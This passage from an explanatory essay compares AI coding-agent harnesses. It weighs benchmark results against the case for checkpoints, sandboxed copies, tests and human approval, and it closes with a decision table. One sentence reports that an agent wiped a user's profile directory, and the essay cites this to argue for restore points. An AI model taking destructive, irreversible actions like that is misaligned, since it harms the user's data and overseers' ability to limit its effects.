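Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. On 45 difficult bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. The median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one.

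micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) examines tests by the software company Ramp, which ran models in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points in the generic harness, and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8. But two models of nearly equal strength, GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder, lost 9.8 and 0.8 points, so strength explains only part of the pattern.

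Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found the same in machine-learning work. They gave one agent a single 24-hour session with a few simple tools, and compared it with four elaborate systems that used search algorithms or teams of agents. With every frontier model they tested, the simple setup did at least as well. One of the elaborate systems had a higher average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and chance could explain that difference.

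*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) reports an experiment by Naresh Jain in which agents built a web service that had to handle many kinds of failure, and 178 hidden tests graded the result. Some runs used a harness that gave the agents detailed specifications and checks to run. Without the harness, GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten runs, at $0.41 per run. With it, the model also passed every test in all ten runs, but each run cost $2.68 and took nearly three times as long.

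### The case that checks and restore points stay useful

The second position is that stronger agents also get longer tasks, with less human review along the way. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes tasks that take days and says users will spend less time checking each step.

A simple calculation shows how longer tasks can cancel out greater reliability. If an agent does each step correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 100 steps without an error is

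0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a better agent is right 99.9% of the time but works for 1,000 steps, its chance is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The second agent is just as likely to make a mistake somewhere but has ten times as much work to lose. The need for checkpoints falls only if reliability improves faster than the length of unsupervised work grows. Real agents correct many of their own errors, so the percentages are too pessimistic, but the same comparison applies to the errors they don't correct.

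Hu and colleagues also found that a more elaborate harness can help strong models more than weak ones. Although OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on ordinary bug fixes shrank from about 6 points to 2.7 as the Qwen models improved, on ProgramBench only the newest models in each family benefited consistently from the extra features. The weaker ones apparently couldn't use them well. Rajasekaran similarly expects the useful combinations of harness parts to change as models improve, rather than become fewer.

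A harness can also make a cheaper model good enough. In Jain's experiment, a low-cost model passed three out of ten runs alone and all ten with the harness, and each successful run with the harness cost less than one from GPT-6 Sol alone. The specifications included worked examples of the failure cases, so the improvement didn't come only from checking. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that improving a harness used to seem pointless because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less. He says that changed with Fable, which was so expensive that developers began to consider which work needed it.

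The two sides are partly talking about different machinery. Plans, special tools and context resets help a model finish a task. They become less valuable when the model can do the task without them, and most of the evidence for the first position concerns this kind of help. Checkpoints, permission limits and isolated copies reduce the damage when the model fails. Opus 5 could write a backup script without help, but it reportedly wiped a user's profile directory. A restore point outside its control would have helped that user.

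Benchmarks can't measure this protection well, because researchers normally throw away the sandbox after each run and a destroyed workspace counts as one failed task. *Harness Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that businesses need safety features that benchmarks don't measure. Even the simple setup that Brilliantov and colleagues tested kept a record of every submission, so a later mistake couldn't ruin an earlier result.

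Validators are somewhere in between. A critic that finds nothing in 100 runs is probably a waste of money, and a better model may make it unnecessary. A test suite is worth keeping for longer because it costs little to run and can catch damage to features the agent wasn't working on.

### Choosing what to use

A team can test whether it needs extra components, such as a critic or a planner, by running a typical task ten times without them and checking the results carefully. If several runs fail, the components may be worth adding. If all ten succeed, they probably aren't, although ten successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. That rate may be acceptable for a web page but far too high for a payment system.

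The table below suggests a starting point, which is a judgment based on the evidence so far because nobody has tested these combinations against each other. A task is "short" if losing the whole attempt would be a minor loss. Tests are "good" if they accept nearly all correct work and reject nearly all faulty work.

| Task | Mistakes are easy to undo | Mistakes are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with good tests | Save a checkpoint first and run the tests once at the end | Run the task on a copy, and let the harness apply the change once the tests pass |
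| Short, with poor tests | Save a checkpoint first and have a person read the changes | Run the task on a copy and have a person approve the effects |
| Long, with good tests | Use the full loop, with a checkpoint after each accepted piece of work, a gate that runs the tests, and a limit on retries | Use the full loop on a copy, and leave the steps that a rollback can't undo until last |
| Long, with poor tests | Agree on criteria for each stage, keep a checkpoint from each, and have a critic run the program | Do the same on a copy, and have a person carry out the final steps |

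For the case in the last row, a critic's objection alone shouldn't trigger a rollback, because critics reject too much correct work. The agent should first try to reproduce the problem, and a person should settle the disagreement if a rollback would discard hours of work.

Fixing a typo on the web shop's checkout page belongs in the first row and needs only a commit and one test run. Adding discount codes throughout the shop is a longer task. If the invoice tests are good, the full loop is worthwhile, and the email to customers has to wait until the end. When a new model arrives, the owner can repeat the ten-run trial and try removing the critic, but should keep the checkpoints and the restrictions on the live database.
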